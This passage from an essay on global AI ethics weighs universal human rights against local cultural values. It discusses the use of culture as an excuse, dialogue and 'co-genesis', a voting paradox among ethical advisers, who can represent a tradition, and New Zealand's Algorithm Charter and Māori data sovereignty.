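Dignity, a central idea in human rights, raises the same problem. *The Alignment of Values* presents it as a possible universal foundation for governing AI. But in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (2025), Rueda and colleagues argue that it has too many meanings for people to use it loosely. Writers have appealed to dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for elderly people.

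### Culture as an excuse

Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) describes two ways people can use culture to justify ignoring an ethical value. They can say that the local culture lacks the value, such as concern for privacy, or that it has a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. Human rights are meant to block both excuses by applying everywhere.

Wong argues that a human rights approach is philosophically incomplete unless it explains what role culture should play, even if the answer is none. Its supporters also have a practical reason to consider local values, because the approach may not be easy to apply outside the West. Cultural difference is therefore a reason to think harder about how to justify and apply a right, but it does not permit anyone to violate that right.

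The claim that privacy has no place in Chinese culture is partly factual, so people can check it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to meet standards on personal data. The ban counts against the claim, although a government can protect people's data from companies and still read the data itself.

The second excuse is harder to answer, because values do conflict and countries may reasonably rank them differently. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) suggests one limit to this excuse, which is that governments accused by other countries of arbitrary killing, slavery or genocide seldom defend these acts as part of their culture. Culture plays a larger role in disputes about other rights, where the disagreement is often about which right should come first.

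In *Situated ethics*, Mager, Eitenberger and colleagues (2025) want communities to help design AI and decide what principles such as privacy mean locally, but would keep universal human rights as a defence against people who abuse power in the name of culture. In the health app example, a community could adopt the family reading, but the daughter could still appeal to her own right to privacy. If her appeal always succeeded, the family reading would have little effect.

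### Dialogue and "co-genesis"

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, argues in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025) that such an ethics faces three obstacles: cultural difference, geopolitics (including nationalism and competition between states), and anthropocentrism, the belief that human beings matter most. A global ethics that considered only people would leave out, for example, the Māori view that led New Zealand to recognise the Whanganui River as a legal person.

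For the first problem, he recommends ongoing dialogue, in which people from different cultures look for common ground instead of starting from a fixed list of principles. Human rights could be part of the result. But he doubts that states will hold such a dialogue while they treat each other as enemies. His fallback is a minimal contract based on self-interest, in which states accept a few rules because conflict without them would be worse for everyone.

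The fallback contract requires less of governments but offers less to weak countries. A state with many data centres and AI companies can demand concessions in return for cooperating, while a poor country with neither has little to bargain with. The contract might therefore keep the peace between the United States and China but leave most African countries with little say.

*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) rejects the choice between universal and local ethics. Younas thinks both sides treat cultures' values as if they were complete before the cultures met. He argues that people create ethical values together through contact between cultures, and that the result is like a mosaic in which each piece remains distinct.

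Younas supports this with two cases. The first compares stories about powerful new beings. Some Western writers imagine advanced AI as a threat to human existence, but Islamic, Confucian and Indigenous traditions include stories in which powerful beings test people morally or restore a balance. The comparison shows that there are other ways of thinking about AI, but it doesn't show which is right about the danger, because a story about a divine test is poor evidence of how a machine will behave.

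The second case uses a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world. Younas finds that they converge on themes such as fairness, transparency and privacy, and takes this as evidence that cultures are already creating an ethics together. But governments can reach the same list by copying a powerful organisation, as Egypt may have done when it adopted principles similar to the OECD's. To distinguish copying from joint creation, a researcher would need drafts and minutes that show who proposed each idea and who changed it.

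Co-genesis is more plausible as a description of how values develop than as a way to settle disputes. Younas says it is not a "single method or procedural template", but a designer who has to answer the father's request today needs some kind of procedure.

### When traditions conflict

*Glocalization of bioethics* takes an optimistic view of such conflicts. It cites an argument by the philosopher James Rachels, who compared a people that ate its dead with one that did not. Both wanted to show respect for the dead, so they shared a value and differed only in practice. But each people could follow its own custom because each had its own dead. If a man with relatives from both peoples died, his relatives would have to decide together what to do with his body.

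One way to decide is to let several ethical theories vote. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) warns that voting or weighing can produce an incoherent compromise that satisfies none of them. In the village clinic example, suppose three advisers vote on whether the council may stop patients' records from being shared. The Kantian thinks the records belong to individual patients and that an owner's refusal is final. The utilitarian accepts village ownership as a useful arrangement, but would override it to save lives.

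| Adviser | Do the records belong to the village? | Is an owner's refusal final? | May the council stop the sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kantian | No | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each adviser is consistent, the majority votes contradict one another. Most advisers agree that the village owns the records, and most agree that an owner's refusal is final, yet most would let the clinic ignore the village's council. The advisers could avoid this contradiction by voting only on whether the clinic may ignore the council. The result would then depend on who chose the advisers, since adding two more communal advisers would turn the council's 2–1 defeat into a 3–2 victory.

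*Glocalization of bioethics* also describes a more promising procedure, which Dove and Özdemir proposed for research ethics committees from different countries. Human rights set a minimum, and the committees may negotiate about anything above it. This minimum would protect the 40 patients who refused, even if the council wanted to share all 2,000 records. The council objects to sharing the other 1,960. The clinic could respect the usual individual rights whether or not it shared those records, so the decision would go to negotiation.

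The answer could change if the villagers were an Indigenous people. The United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights recognises their right to control their heritage, including human and genetic resources. The council could argue that its right to refuse was part of the minimum, and the clinic could reply that patients have a right to health. Although a minimum can rule out the worst outcomes, it doesn't establish which of the rights it includes should take priority.

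### Who represents a tradition

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* proposes that a United Nations institution for governing AI draw on regional perspectives. It warns that rules made without the Global South would impose a foreign culture there, and that people from the region may be at a disadvantage in international meetings because colonial history has disrupted the concepts they use in moral reasoning.

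Suppose the institution gave Africa one seat and asked its delegate what Ubuntu requires. A delegate chosen by governments might say, as the African Union's strategy does, that Ubuntu puts the community above the individual. The University of Cape Town describes researchers who interpret Ubuntu through feminism and reject both Western individualism and patriarchal versions of communal ethics. They draw attention to women farmers and caregivers displaced or harmed by mines and electronic waste. To represent both views, a single delegate would have to report that they conflict.

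Regional seats would also leave out peoples who are minorities within their regions. A Māori organisation that disagreed with New Zealand's government would have no obvious place in a delegation from the Pacific. The institution could let dissenting groups submit their own statements, which would show other delegates that the tradition was divided, but it would still have to decide which groups to hear.

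Oguine and colleagues add that participation alone does not remove inequalities of power, and they call for institutions that keep negotiating and revising what shared values mean. Regular revision would give a group that lost the first debate another chance, but it would also favour governments and companies that could afford to send people to every meeting.

### Naming a tradition without changing anything

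An organisation can invite people from a tradition, mention their philosophy and change nothing. Researchers can do something similar by fitting a tradition into an existing category. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026) lists Confucian ethics as a kind of virtue ethics, alongside Aristotle's and Thomas Aquinas's, and describes it as centred on social harmony and respect. Some philosophers defend this classification, but such a general label leaves out the specific duties of parents, children, teachers and rulers, so a system could score well on "Confucian virtue ethics" by being polite.

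Government agencies that sign New Zealand's Algorithm Charter promise to work in partnership with Māori and to include Māori perspectives when they develop and use algorithms. They also promise human oversight and ways to appeal. But according to *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, by the law firm Buddle Findlay, the charter is voluntary and does not define which algorithms it covers.

Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, had called the draft charter's wording "weak and vague" in its *TMR Submission on the Algorithm charter* (2020). It also said the draft assumed algorithms were useful without giving evidence, particularly of their usefulness for Māori. An agency that consults Māori only about how to use an algorithm has already decided to use it.

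RNZ (2022), the national broadcaster, reported on a review of the charter's first year. Twenty-eight agencies had signed, but people still had few ways to challenge a decision made with an algorithm, and the government had no plan to act on the findings. The Open Government Partnership's account is more favourable. It says the review found that the charter had changed agencies' practice and led them to adopt new risk-management policies. Both accounts may be accurate. New risk policies are a real change, but an agency could write them without considering Māori ideas.

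A stricter test would require each agency to name a decision that would have been different without the Māori commitment, such as abandoning a system or giving an *iwi* control over a dataset. If no agency could name one, the commitment would probably be symbolic. The test is imperfect because an agency might have reached the same decision for other reasons, and a tradition can support a decision without changing it. Te Hiku Media would pass because it refused to sell its recordings.
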